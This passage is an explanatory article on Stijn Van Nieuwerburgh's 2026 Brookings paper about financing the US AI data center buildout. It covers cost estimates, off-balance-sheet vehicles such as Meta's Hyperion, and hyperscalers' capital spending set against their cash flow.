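# Van Nieuwerburgh's 2026 Brookings paper on AI investment that exceeds company cash flows

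## The paper, its claim and the financial terms it uses

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) is an economics paper about who pays for the "AI buildout", the construction of data centers, their power supply and the computing equipment inside them. Large technology companies used to own much of this and pay for it out of what their businesses earned. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that AI has made the construction too expensive for that, that outside investors now supply a growing share of the money, and that the contracts with those investors make the risk larger and harder to see.

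Van Nieuwerburgh is a professor of real estate and finance at Columbia Business School, where he co-directs a center for real estate research. His field explains the paper's angle, because to a lender, a data center is a building with a tenant, and a loan against it is only as safe as the tenant's rent. Markus' Academy's *Stijin Van Nieuwerburgh on AI Data Centers* (2026) summarizes a Princeton webinar in which he likened data center leases to corporate bonds.

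He presented the paper at the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity, which is both a conference and a journal. The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, holds the conference twice a year. The economists Janice Eberly of Northwestern University and Jón Steinsson of the University of California, Berkeley edit the papers. Brookings states that each publication gives only its author's views, not the institution's.

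The paper went through three versions in seven months. Van Nieuwerburgh's first full draft is dated 20 March 2026, the day after the webinar. The conference draft is from 4 September, for the meeting on 24 and 25 September. On 5 October the National Bureau of Economic Research, a nonprofit that circulates economists' work before journal publication, issued the paper as working paper 35865.

Between spring and autumn, the estimated cost rose from 8.2 trillion dollars to 10.3 trillion, and Van Nieuwerburgh made a stronger claim about cash. In March he wrote that the investment was more than even the largest firms could "comfortably fund" on their own balance sheets. By September he expected five of them together to spend more in 2026 than the cash their businesses would bring in.

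The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had already forecast the same shift from operating cash flow to debt, and a rapidly growing role for private lenders, in *Financing the AI boom*, published on 7 January 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh adds an estimate of the size, an overview of the contracts, and a detailed study of one deal, for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana.

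### The argument in five steps

In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh claimed that AI is causing an unusual wave of physical investment, that the ownership and financing of that investment are changing, and that the new arrangements alter who carries the risk and how visible it is. His argument can be divided into five steps, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others.

1. The buildout is very large. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to take a bigger share of US output than canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecommunications did in their own booms.
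2. It costs more than the companies demanding it generate. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026, for the first time.
3. Outside money fills the gap. Property developers, infrastructure funds and private equity firms buy ownership stakes in data centers, while banks, private credit funds and bond investors lend against them.
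4. The contracts that bring this money in raise leverage and hide obligations. In Van Nieuwerburgh's phrase, they "transform rather than eliminate risk": a technology company can report little debt while the data center it uses carries a great deal.
5. The result is a set of risks that investors and regulators need to measure. Long loans now depend on uncertain demand for AI, on equipment that ages fast, on timely deliveries of power and chips, and on a handful of tenants staying solvent.

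These steps rest on different kinds of evidence. The size of the buildout is a forecast to 2032, based partly on plans that companies may drop. The comparison of spending with cash flow requires only published accounts and a projection for one year. For leverage and hidden obligations, Van Nieuwerburgh relies on the terms of actual deals, mainly Hyperion, which may not be typical.

The cash shortfall also explains less about the contracts than the sequence suggests. A company that spends more than it earns can raise outside money openly by selling ordinary bonds in its own name, and according to the webinar summary from Markus' Academy, such borrowing has surged. Columbia Business School wrote in its article on the earlier draft that the biggest companies "can't — or don't want to" pay for everything themselves. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh attributes the unwillingness to the fact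 that debt in a separate entity puts less pressure on a company's credit rating and, more importantly, on its share price. He reasons that investors value a company like Meta as a fast-growing software business and would pay less for an owner of heavy infrastructure. If that is the main motive, such deals would continue even if cash flow caught up with spending.

### The financial terms, with an invented company

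Millbrook Hosting is an imaginary company that runs computers for local businesses. Its customers pay it 30 million dollars a year, and it spends 20 million on wages, electricity, interest and taxes. The remaining 10 million is its operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it pays for long-lived assets.

Millbrook now wants a new computer hall costing 40 million dollars. Spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines is called capital expenditure, or "capex". Companies report it separately from running costs because a hall is used for years, while an electricity bill covers one month. Operating cash flow covers 10 million dollars of the price, and the remaining 30 million is the funding gap.

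Outside money comes as debt or equity. Lenders receive interest and a fixed repayment. Equity investors become part-owners and receive whatever remains after the lenders are paid, which can be a lot or nothing. Equity investors therefore take the first loss. Leverage is debt as a share of the value of the assets it finances. Millbrook starts with assets worth 100 million dollars and debts of 20 million, so its leverage is 20 percent.

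Suppose Millbrook simply borrows the 30 million. Its assets are then 140 million and its debts 50 million, so its leverage rises to about 36 percent. Its lenders have recourse to the whole company, which means that if the new hall stands empty, they can demand repayment from everything else Millbrook owns and earns. The interest they charge depends heavily on Millbrook's credit rating, a grade from an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's that reflects how likely a borrower is to repay. The higher grades are called "investment grade", and borrowers who hold them pay lower interest.

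Millbrook could also set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that owns only the hall and borrows against it. An investment fund puts in 3 million dollars of equity and Millbrook puts in 1 million, which makes the vehicle a joint venture. Lenders provide the other 36 million. Millbrook leases the hall from the vehicle, which uses the rent to repay the lenders. The leverage on the hall is 90 percent. That is above the 70 to 80 percent that Van Nieuwerburgh gave in March as the usual figure for data center buildings and their power supply, but Hyperion's leverage is also about 90 percent.

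Millbrook's reported leverage falls to about 18 percent, because it still reports 20 million of debt while the year's cash has raised its assets to 110 million. The fund controls the vehicle, so Millbrook does not add the vehicle's 36 million of debt to its own. The lease begins only when the hall opens, so accounting rules do not yet require Millbrook to record the future rent as a liability. Such obligations are called "off balance sheet". But the debt that depends on Millbrook's business has risen from 20 million to 56 million, more than the 50 million it would have owed by borrowing in its own name.

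It matters which company holds the debt when the hall's value falls. If the hall loses a tenth of its value, or 4 million dollars, the vehicle's equity is wiped out and the lenders bear any further loss. If Millbrook had owned the hall directly, the same fall would have reduced its shareholders' 90 million dollars of equity by less than 5 percent, and the lenders would have lost nothing.

The vehicle's lenders have no claim on Millbrook beyond the rent it has promised, and they may want more protection. They can ask for a residual value guarantee, under which Millbrook pays the difference if it leaves at the end of the lease and the hall then sells for less than an agreed sum. This guarantee is a contingent obligation, meaning that it falls due only if a particular event occurs. It restores some of the recourse to Millbrook that lenders gave up by lending to a separate entity, and it too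 can stay off Millbrook's balance sheet.

The 36 million can come from a bank, or from investment funds and insurers that lend directly to companies and projects, which is called private credit. A bank can also make the loan and pass it on through securitization, in which a financial firm pools loans or lease payments and sells investors bonds that those payments will repay. Each extra step brings in more money and adds another party between the hall and the people whose savings are at risk.

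### Hyperscalers and AI labs

Two groups of companies create the demand for all this construction, and lenders treat them differently. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud and internet companies. Van Nieuwerburgh counts five and compares their spending with their cash flow. All five had investment-grade ratings when he wrote the March draft. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their time) and rent most of their computing capacity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating in March, and Van Nieuwerburgh judged that such firms could not support large infrastructure loans on their own.

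A landlord wants a tenant that lenders trust to pay rent for twenty years, such as a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler leases the building and sells computing capacity to the AI lab under a separate contract. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the labs as in effect renting the hyperscalers' balance sheet strength along with their machines.

Lenders to the data center thus rely on the hyperscaler's credit rating, while part of the money that justifies the building has to come from the lab and, ultimately, the lab's customers. If the lab stops paying, the hyperscaler still owes the rent, so the lender is safe as long as the hyperscaler can absorb the loss. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that the hyperscalers themselves depend on a fairly small number of large AI developers and business clients. The groups overlap, since Alphabet and Meta also train frontier models, but these two companies have large established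 businesses to pay for that work.

Looking only at the hyperscalers' own accounts can therefore mislead. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the same five companies have manageable conventional leverage, but that leverage is one part of a wider financing system. An institution that holds technology shares, infrastructure funds and real estate debt may think it is diversified, but all of them could lose value together if demand for AI falls short of expectations.

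### What Van Nieuwerburgh does not claim

Some of the coverage has made stronger claims than the paper. Schneider's (2026) Reuters report, published the day before the presentation, was titled *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. Systemic risk is the danger that losses in one part of the financial system spread until lending across the economy suffers. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that it would be "premature to conclude" that AI infrastructure poses such a risk in the sense of past credit booms. He asked under what conditions the risks could become systemic and how they would spread. He still held that view in October, according to *史上最大投资潮！* (2026), Xu Chao's (许超) article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn about his appearance on a Brookings podcast.

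He told reporters in September that the opacity of the special-purpose vehicles was "somewhat reminiscent" of the subprime mortgage crisis, when complicated home loan securities failed and helped cause the recession of 2007 to 2009. His comparison was about opacity and did not predict the same outcome.

Van Nieuwerburgh does not call the boom a bubble. Eberly stressed this when she introduced the podcast, adding that bubbles are always tricky to judge. In a passage of the September text that Schneider quotes, he writes that the developments "do not imply that financial distress is imminent", and that growing use of AI, busy data centers and better models could produce the steady income the loans require. He does see "meaningful downside risk" if expectations change. Because that claim is conditional, neither a quiet year or two nor a fall in technology shares would settle whether it is right.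 The size of the shortfall, the leverage on the projects and the terms of the guarantees are easier to check.

He does not argue against building, either. He told Columbia Business School that investors in big construction booms often get overexcited and take on too much debt, but that this "doesn't mean these are not important, productive investments". In the March webinar he set out the optimistic case that data center vacancy was at a record low, rents were rising at a record pace, some of the world's financially strongest companies were providing capital, and developers were not starting projects without knowing who would occupy them. Those were the conditions in early 2026, however, and the Hyperion bonds do not mature until 2049.

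## What the buildout is estimated to cost

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the size of the buildout by pricing one data center campus, multiplying that price by the capacity he expects companies to build in the United States, and comparing the total with the country's expected output. The campus price is fairly easy to check, but the capacity is much less certain because it depends on how many announced projects go ahead.

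### One campus

Van Nieuwerburgh's example is a campus for training AI models that draws 200 megawatts (MW) of electricity. In a year, it would use about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. Some of that power goes to cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness measures this overhead by dividing a site's total power by the power its computers receive. He assumes a ratio of 1.2, which leaves 166.7 MW for computing.

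That power feeds racks, the cabinets that hold the machines. A rack of conventional servers often used 5 to 10 kilowatts. The rack in his example, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, uses about 142 kilowatts because it holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI. The campus can therefore power about 1,170 racks, or some 84,000 GPUs. Racks this dense increasingly need liquid cooling piped directly to the chips, and many older data centers cannot house them without a major refit.

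| Part of the campus | Cost for 200 MW | Cost per gigawatt (1,000 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Data center facility | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
| Additional power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| Computing (IT) equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion |

The racks cost about 4 million dollars each, so 1,170 of them account for 4.7 billion of the 5.6 billion dollars spent on equipment. Networking, storage and other hardware make up the rest. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh reached the same 5.6 billion more roughly, by assuming that 70 percent of the campus's capacity would serve GPU work, at 40 million dollars per MW. The September version is easier to check because it is based on a particular product.

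Meta's Hyperion data center provides a partial check on these estimates. The March draft puts its capacity at about 2 gigawatts (GW) and its cost at around 30 billion dollars, or 15 billion per GW. That is close to the 13 billion per GW that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for the facility and its power supply, and far too little to include the chips.

### From one campus to 10.3 trillion dollars

After allowing for cancellations, Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to finish 183 GW of new US capacity between 2025 and 2032, and another 118 GW after that. The 183 GW is more than three times the roughly 57 GW that Schneider says is currently installed. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), the paper's model includes a further 226.9 GW that companies never complete. That is 43 percent of the total pipeline of about 527 GW.

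Building 183 GW of capacity at $41 billion per GW costs $7.5 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's total for 2025 to 2032 is $10.3 trillion, which is $2.8 trillion higher for two reasons.

- **Rising prices.** The 41 billion is a 2025 price. In the Brookings podcast, which 许 transcribed in Chinese, Van Nieuwerburgh explained that he raises it by 4 percent a year.
- **Early spending on later projects.** A campus that opens in 2034 needs land, foundations and grid equipment well before then, and the total includes whatever companies spend on such projects by the end of 2032.

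By a rough calculation, price increases would raise the cost of the 183 GW from 7.5 trillion to about 8.6 trillion dollars if companies built it at an even pace. The remaining 1.7 trillion of the 10.3 trillion would then be early spending, equal to a little over a quarter of what the later 118 GW would cost at the prices of the early 2030s. Price increases would account for more of the total if companies built later, but even if all the spending fell in 2032, they would raise the cost only to 9.9 trillion, so some of the 10.3 trillion must pay for data centers that will not be open by the end of the period.

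The $10.3 trillion total does not seem to include replacement chips. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes it to new projects, some finished by 2032 and some later, and does not mention refitting campuses that are already open. AI chips age much faster than buildings, so the omission could matter. Replacing the equipment in 50 GW of capacity before the end of 2032 would cost another $1.4 trillion at 2025 prices.

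Aaron Klein, the Brookings senior fellow who interviewed Van Nieuwerburgh for the podcast, challenged the assumption about rising prices by pointing out that computing has long been getting cheaper. Van Nieuwerburgh replied that he measures data centers by the power they draw rather than the calculations they perform. A better chip does more calculations per watt, but a rack of the newest chips can cost more than the rack it replaces. He added that cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

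This is a good reason to doubt that the price per megawatt will fall, but it does not show that the price will rise 4 percent a year. If the price stays flat, the same rough calculation gives a total of about $8.8 trillion.

### What changed between March and September

The March draft had a larger buildout but a lower total cost. In it, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that announced and planned projects could add "as much as 200 gigawatts" between 2026 and 2032. He multiplied that by the same 41 billion dollars per gigawatt, without including price increases or later projects, and got 8.2 trillion dollars. Spread over eight years, and assuming the economy grows by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, this came to 2.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year.

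By September, Van Nieuwerburgh expected 17 GW less capacity by 2032, and the price of a campus in 2025 had not changed. The extra $2.1 trillion therefore comes from counting the spending more fully, not from companies announcing more data centers over the summer.

The buildout's estimated annual cost rose to 3.63 percent of GDP, or about 1.3 trillion dollars. Most of the increase comes from the larger total, and a small part from a more cautious assumption about economic growth. In the podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that the share would be about 3.5 percent under the March assumption of 5 percent annual growth before adjusting for inflation. If AI raised growth to 4 percent a year after adjusting for inflation, which would be exceptionally fast for the United States, the share would still be about 3 percent.

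### Comparison with earlier construction booms

Van Nieuwerburgh's claim that this is the largest American infrastructure boom is based on a comparison of average yearly investment as a share of GDP. He revised most of the historical figures between the two drafts.

| Boom | September 2026 version | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | 0.66% | not included |
| Railroads | 2.24% (1870–1890) | 2.4% (1865–1890) |
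| Electrification | 0.5% | 1.1% (1905–1925) |
| Interstate highways | 1.1% | 1.6% (1956–1973) |
| Telecommunications and fiber | 1.10% (1996–2003) | 0.8% (1996–2003) |
| AI buildout (forecast) | 3.63% (2025–2032) | 2.8% (2025–2032) |

The electrification figure fell by more than half, and the telecommunications figure rose by more than a third although the years stayed the same. Revisions this large suggest that none of the historical shares is precise, but AI comes first and railroads second in both versions. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as telling reporters, "It's 50% larger than the second-largest". In the September figures, the gap is slightly more than 60 percent.

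Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledged in the podcast that the historical estimates do not all use the same method. Railroad investment exceeded 4 percent of GDP in some years, so the AI buildout might not set a single-year record. The railroad figure excludes locomotives and other rolling stock.

That omission weakens the comparison more than Van Nieuwerburgh suggested. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the AI figure, and it is arguably to a data center what trains are to a railroad. Without it, the AI buildout would average roughly 1.2 percent of GDP, about the same as the highways and half as much as the railroads. A fair comparison would include equipment on both sides, which would raise the railroad figure, though he does not give the amount. The AI buildout would probably still be larger, but by less than 60 percent.

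The comparison also sets a forecast against actual spending. For AI to match the railroads' 2.24 percent, the forecast total would have to fall from 10.3 trillion dollars to about 6.4 trillion. Building much less capacity would lower it that far, but neither flat prices nor fast economic growth would.

### How much of the planned capacity companies will build

Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters in September that 183 GW was a conservative estimate. It is lower than companies' announced plans imply, but it looks high next to other forecasts.

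BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, forecast in July that US data centers would have 194 GW of total capacity by 2035, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. Adding 183 GW to the 57 GW already installed would bring the total to as much as 240 GW by 2032. The two sources may define capacity differently, but the gap is wide. Under BloombergNEF's forecast, companies would add about 137 GW by 2035, which would cost $5.6 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's 2025 price per GW. Even after price increases, spending at that pace might not exceed the railroads' share of GDP.

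BloombergNEF's forecast was 83 percent higher than the one it made the previous December, because more projects had entered the pipeline. Mark Daly, who co-wrote the forecast, told Latitude Media that the United States is a very tough place to build data centers at the moment and that he could not guarantee the planned projects would come online.

Announced capacity is a poor guide to what will be built, partly because developers count the same project more than once. They may request grid connections at several sites while working out where they can build. In Texas, such requests total more than five times the state's existing electricity supply, according to EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026). The article takes its 35 percent figure from an analysis of thousands of planned facilities but does not say who conducted it.

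In Van Nieuwerburgh's model, companies eventually complete 57 percent of the pipeline. If they completed only 35 percent of his 527 GW, they would build 184 GW, almost exactly what he expects by 2032, and have nothing left to build afterward. Without the early spending on projects finishing after 2032, the total would fall to roughly 8.6 trillion dollars, or 3 percent of GDP a year.

London Economics International raised doubts about such forecasts before the Brookings paper, in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025). The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned the report to evaluate the projections that utilities use to justify expanding the grid. The client's interests call for some caution, though the duplicate requests in Texas are a clear example of the problem.

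Local resistance is growing too. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) lists community acceptance among the industry's serious challenges, along with energy supply and the soundness of the business itself. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported that by September, opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment were threatening even prominent projects backed by big technology companies. Developers were responding with more flexible plans and with technologies they had once considered too unwieldy.

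Delays affect the total less than cancellations do. Up to half of the capacity due in 2026 could be late (Patrizio 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). But if a campus opens in 2033 instead of 2032, its owners will still have spent most of the money by the end of 2032. Delays are a bigger problem for the lenders, who may have to wait for their income.

Higher interest rates could also lead companies to cancel projects, but Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that companies are "so gung-ho to build these things" that recent increases would not deter much development. In the same briefing he predicted that oversupply would arrive "sooner or later" and that prices would then collapse. If this happened well before 2032, companies would presumably cancel many of the projects in his forecast and never spend the full 10.3 trillion.

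### Whether there is enough power and enough chips

Van Nieuwerburgh writes that the buildout would double the electricity consumption of the US residential sector, meaning the new data centers would use about as much electricity as all American homes do now. His figures support this, since at 170,000 households per 200 MW, 183 GW would power about 155 million households.

New power plants cannot meet that demand quickly. Rhodium Group, a research firm, modeled several levels of data center demand and found largely the same amount of new generating capacity through 2030 in each. Long waits for grid connections and a shortage of gas turbines limit what companies can add. In the higher-demand scenarios, existing gas and coal plants run more often and supply 55 to 85 percent of the additional electricity. The shortage of new plants therefore slows the buildout but does not set a firm limit on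 it, at least until existing plants are running at full capacity.

Many developers plan to avoid waiting for the grid by building their own gas plants. BloombergNEF has counted 165 GW of proposed gas generation alongside US data centers, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). That would supply nearly all of the 183 GW, but these plants are also only proposals and need the same scarce turbines.

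As a different check, based on chip supply, Goldman Sachs used Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data center revenue to estimate how much investment in buildings, power and equipment the chips would require. It arrived at 765 billion dollars in 2026, rising to 1.6 trillion in 2031. Tews (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Is a New Asset Class*, gives the bank's total for those six years as about 7.6 trillion.

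That is an average of 1.27 trillion dollars a year, almost the same as Van Nieuwerburgh's 1.29 trillion. But the two estimates are not directly comparable, because Nvidia sells chips worldwide and Van Nieuwerburgh counts only the United States. Both can be right only if nearly all the chips go to American data centers or competing chips fill much of the gap. Otherwise, chip sales would have to exceed Wall Street's expectations for Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast to be right. Goldman Sachs did not try to forecast demand for AI, so its figures cannot show whether they will.

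A March opinion article in the IMF's magazine (IMF, 2026) also gave a lower worldwide figure, estimating that data centers might require 6.7 trillion dollars in capital spending by 2030.

### What companies are already spending

Only the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can be checked against company accounts and plans. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital expenditure of the same five hyperscalers. They thank Van Nieuwerburgh for comments, but they used company filings and forecasts rather than his model of data center capacity.

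| Year | Capital expenditure of the five companies | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

These numbers differ slightly in scope from Van Nieuwerburgh's. The shares are too high because they include spending abroad and on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, though leaving out other companies that build AI data centers has the opposite effect. Wachter and Wachter put the spending of five of those other companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, at about 38 billion dollars in 2025. The figure for 2027 is their own estimate, since none of the five large companies had issued formal guidance for that year.

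With those reservations, spending in 2026 is above the average for the railroad boom and well above the peak of the telecommunications boom, which Wachter and Wachter put at about 1.5 percent of GDP. It is far below the average of 3.63 percent that Van Nieuwerburgh expects for 2025 to 2032. To reach that average after two lower years, spending would have to average a little over 4 percent of GDP from 2027 to 2032. If it instead rose to 3.4 percent in 2027 and stayed there, the eight-year average would be 3 percent.

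## The technology companies' spending against their own cash flow

Van Nieuwerburgh's main evidence that the buildout needs outside money comes from the accounts of the five hyperscalers. He reports that their combined capital expenditure grew by about a third a year, from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He projects that it will double to more than $800 billion in 2026 and expects it to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Wachter and Wachter's totals are somewhat lower but also show spending doubling.

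The companies' accounts for the first nine months of 2026 narrowly support Van Nieuwerburgh. In *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, Ehsan (2026) gives total capital expenditure as 556.9 billion dollars and operating cash flow as 542.9 billion. Spending had never exceeded operating cash flow before in data going back to 2011. Operating cash flow was a record, up 29 percent in a year, but capital expenditure had doubled. Reuters added up the results from company filings and market data, according to *回购金额骤降83%！微软、谷歌、亚马逊、Meta、甲骨文曝出大消息* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 东方财富网.

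Van Nieuwerburgh's claim covers the whole year, and the last quarter is unlikely to prove it wrong. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the 2026 spending plans of the four companies other than Oracle at 720 to 740 billion dollars, of which they had spent a little over 515 billion by the end of September. Adding their remaining planned spending to the nine-month total for all five companies gives roughly 760 to 780 billion, before Oracle's last quarter, so 800 billion looks about right or slightly high. To finish the year in surplus, the companies would need their operating cash flow to rise by more than 25% from the third quarter to the fourth. Holiday sales help Amazon, but probably not enough to produce that increase.

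Other sources give different accounts of the crossover. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reported a September forecast from Arete Research, a London firm, that spending would stay just below operating cash flow. Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts the crossover for the largest technology firms in the third quarter of 2025. That does not fit these companies, because the four largest still had about 60 billion dollars left after capital expenditure in that quarter, calculated from the growth rates in 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), a Chinese market report. The New York Fed post may cover a different group, since its list of major AI firms omits Microsoft and includes OpenAI and Anthropic.

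### How large the funding gap is

In the narrow sense, the funding gap is capital expenditure minus operating cash flow. The same sum with the sign reversed is "free cash flow", the figure that investors usually quote. A company has other bills too. It may pay dividends to its shareholders, buy back its own shares, and repay debts that fall due. Interest does not need adding, because companies reporting under American rules normally deduct it before arriving at operating cash flow. The amount that a company must find from savings, new borrowing or new shares is therefore:

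capital expenditure + dividends + share buybacks + debt repayments − operating cash flow

The table applies this to the five companies, using Ehsan's figures and leaving out debt repayments. The first two entries for 2025 were calculated from that year's free cash flow and the growth rate of operating cash flow.

| Five companies combined | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
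| Operating cash flow | about $421 billion | $542.9 billion |
| Capital expenditure | about $277 billion | $556.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $143.5 billion | −$14.0 billion |
| Dividends | $33.9 billion | $37.0 billion |
| Share buybacks | $81.8 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Left after dividends and buybacks | $27.8 billion | −$64.6 billion |

Before dividends and buybacks, the gap was 14 billion dollars, or less than 3 percent of operating cash flow. Including them raises it to 64.6 billion. A year earlier, the companies had paid for everything in the table and had almost 28 billion left.

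The 64.6 billion does not include debt repayments. A company that repays a 10 billion dollar bond by selling another needs 10 billion from investors but owes the same amount as before. Repayments affect how much companies have to raise in a given year, while the other items determine how fast their debt grows or their savings shrink.

The exact date of the crossover matters less under the wider definition. With dividends at their 2026 level, the five companies need savings or outside money once capital expenditure passes 93 percent of operating cash flow. They would therefore need it whether spending stops just short of operating cash flow, as Arete forecast, or passes it, as Van Nieuwerburgh projects.

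### The companies one by one

The companies in the combined total differ widely. The figures below are for July to September 2026. They come from Ehsan and two Chinese reports on the October results, 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, and 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Amazon's operating cash flow is calculated from its other two figures.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
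|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $42 billion | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | $18.6 billion |

Amazon's deficit was larger than the four companies' combined deficit, which 中财网 puts at 25 billion dollars. It is also the most persistent. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of 168.3 billion for the twelve months to September and free cash flow of minus 42.4 billion, down from 14.8 billion a year earlier. The company plans to spend 220 billion in 2026, up from 128 billion in 2025, though D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that this covers robots and satellites as well as AI.

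Alphabet's deficit came partly from unusual payments. 王 reports that the company paid a European Union fine of 5.2 billion dollars during the quarter, and that the deficit would otherwise have been a little under 4 billion dollars. Alphabet was also building up stocks of the AI chips it designs and has begun selling to other companies. Accountants treat spending on unsold stock as an operating item, so it lowered Alphabet's operating cash flow and does not appear in its capital expenditure.

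Meta had its first quarter of negative free cash flow, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). The shortfall was small, but a year earlier Meta had free cash flow of $10.6 billion.

Microsoft was the only one of the four in surplus. Some of the surplus arose because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, so the company spent less than planned. Ehsan reports that Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter, so the surplus will probably shrink.

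Oracle is harder to compare because its financial year ends in May. Subtracting Fitzgerald's count for the other four companies from the five-company spending total leaves roughly 40 billion dollars for Oracle, though the two counts may treat leases differently. The combined totals do not show how much of the shortfall is Oracle's.

The quarterly figures also show that the combined shortfall is recent. The four companies' third-quarter deficit exceeds the five-company deficit of 14 billion dollars for the full nine months. Unless Oracle had a large surplus over the summer, the group's cash flow still covered its spending in the first half of the year. The third quarter was worse partly because growth in operating cash flow had slowed. 中财网 reports that the four companies' operating cash flow grew only 10.4 percent from a year earlier, while their capital expenditure grew 108 percent.

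### Whether the companies need outside money

A company whose spending exceeds its cash flow can stop buying back shares, draw on its savings or build less before it turns to investors. Van Nieuwerburgh infers from the shortfall that the companies will need outside finance, but that inference is only as strong as the case that they cannot or will not take these steps.

The companies have already made most of the buyback cuts they can. Alphabet and Meta spent 66.5 billion dollars on their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026, according to 李's *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低* (2026). Amazon had nothing to cut, since it pays no dividend and has not bought back shares since 2022. Microsoft accounts for nearly all the remaining buybacks. If it had stopped too, the five companies would still have had to find 51 billion dollars over the nine months.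 They could also cut dividends, but 李 notes that investors regard these as a long-term commitment, and the companies raised them.

Some of the companies can also draw on savings. Phillips reports that Meta has more than 82 billion dollars in cash and securities. That would cover deficits like the third quarter's for nearly ten years, though this estimate is generous because Meta's spending is still rising. With these savings, Meta did not have to raise money in the autumn of 2026 to pay its bills.

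Some of the borrowing also came before any shortfall. Microsoft sold 25 billion dollars of bonds on 29 October, its first in dollars since 2017, just after a quarter in which it had 18.6 billion left after capital expenditure. Meta's partners raised the debt for Hyperion in October 2025, when Meta also had a surplus. Alphabet had a deficit, but it raised 41 billion dollars from lenders and new shares, more than four times what it needed to cover it. These deals do not refute Van Nieuwerburgh, since companies that expect bigger bills have good reason to borrow early, but they show that current cash flow is a poor guide to when a company will raise money, or how much.

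A shortage of cash also does not explain why a company would choose an expensive form of borrowing, since a company that merely lacked cash would have taken the cheaper loan. In the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the Hyperion vehicle's bonds yield 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on bonds in its own name. Meta bears the extra interest, which comes to more than 5 billion dollars over the life of the bonds, through higher rent. In *Data Centers*, the slides for his March webinar, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) lists financial flexibility and the protection of credit ratings and share valuations as benefits of such deals.

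The fall in Meta's shares in October gives some support to the idea that valuation matters. They fell 7 percent in a day after the company beat analysts' expectations for revenue and adjusted earnings and raised the lower end of its spending plans. Phillips takes this as a sign that investors are growing wary of spending on data centers. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and whether or not Hyperion was on Meta's balance sheet, investors could see that the company's free cash flow had turned negative.

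The companies most firmly reject the remaining option, which is to build less. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company had to invest to keep its lead in cloud computing and could afford to, according to 鲍. The "need" in Van Nieuwerburgh's argument therefore depends on how much the companies have chosen to build. If lenders charged much higher interest, the companies would presumably delay some projects.

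The evidence that a company needed to borrow is strongest for Amazon, which has a large deficit and no payouts to cut. So far, Meta and Microsoft could have paid for their recent spending without new borrowing. None of the figures shows that any company needs a special-purpose vehicle, and Van Nieuwerburgh's account of Hyperion suggests that using one there was a choice.

### What capital expenditure leaves out

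The comparison so far uses the companies' reported capital expenditure, which omits a growing part of what is built for them. The shortfall therefore understates how far the buildout exceeds their cash flow.

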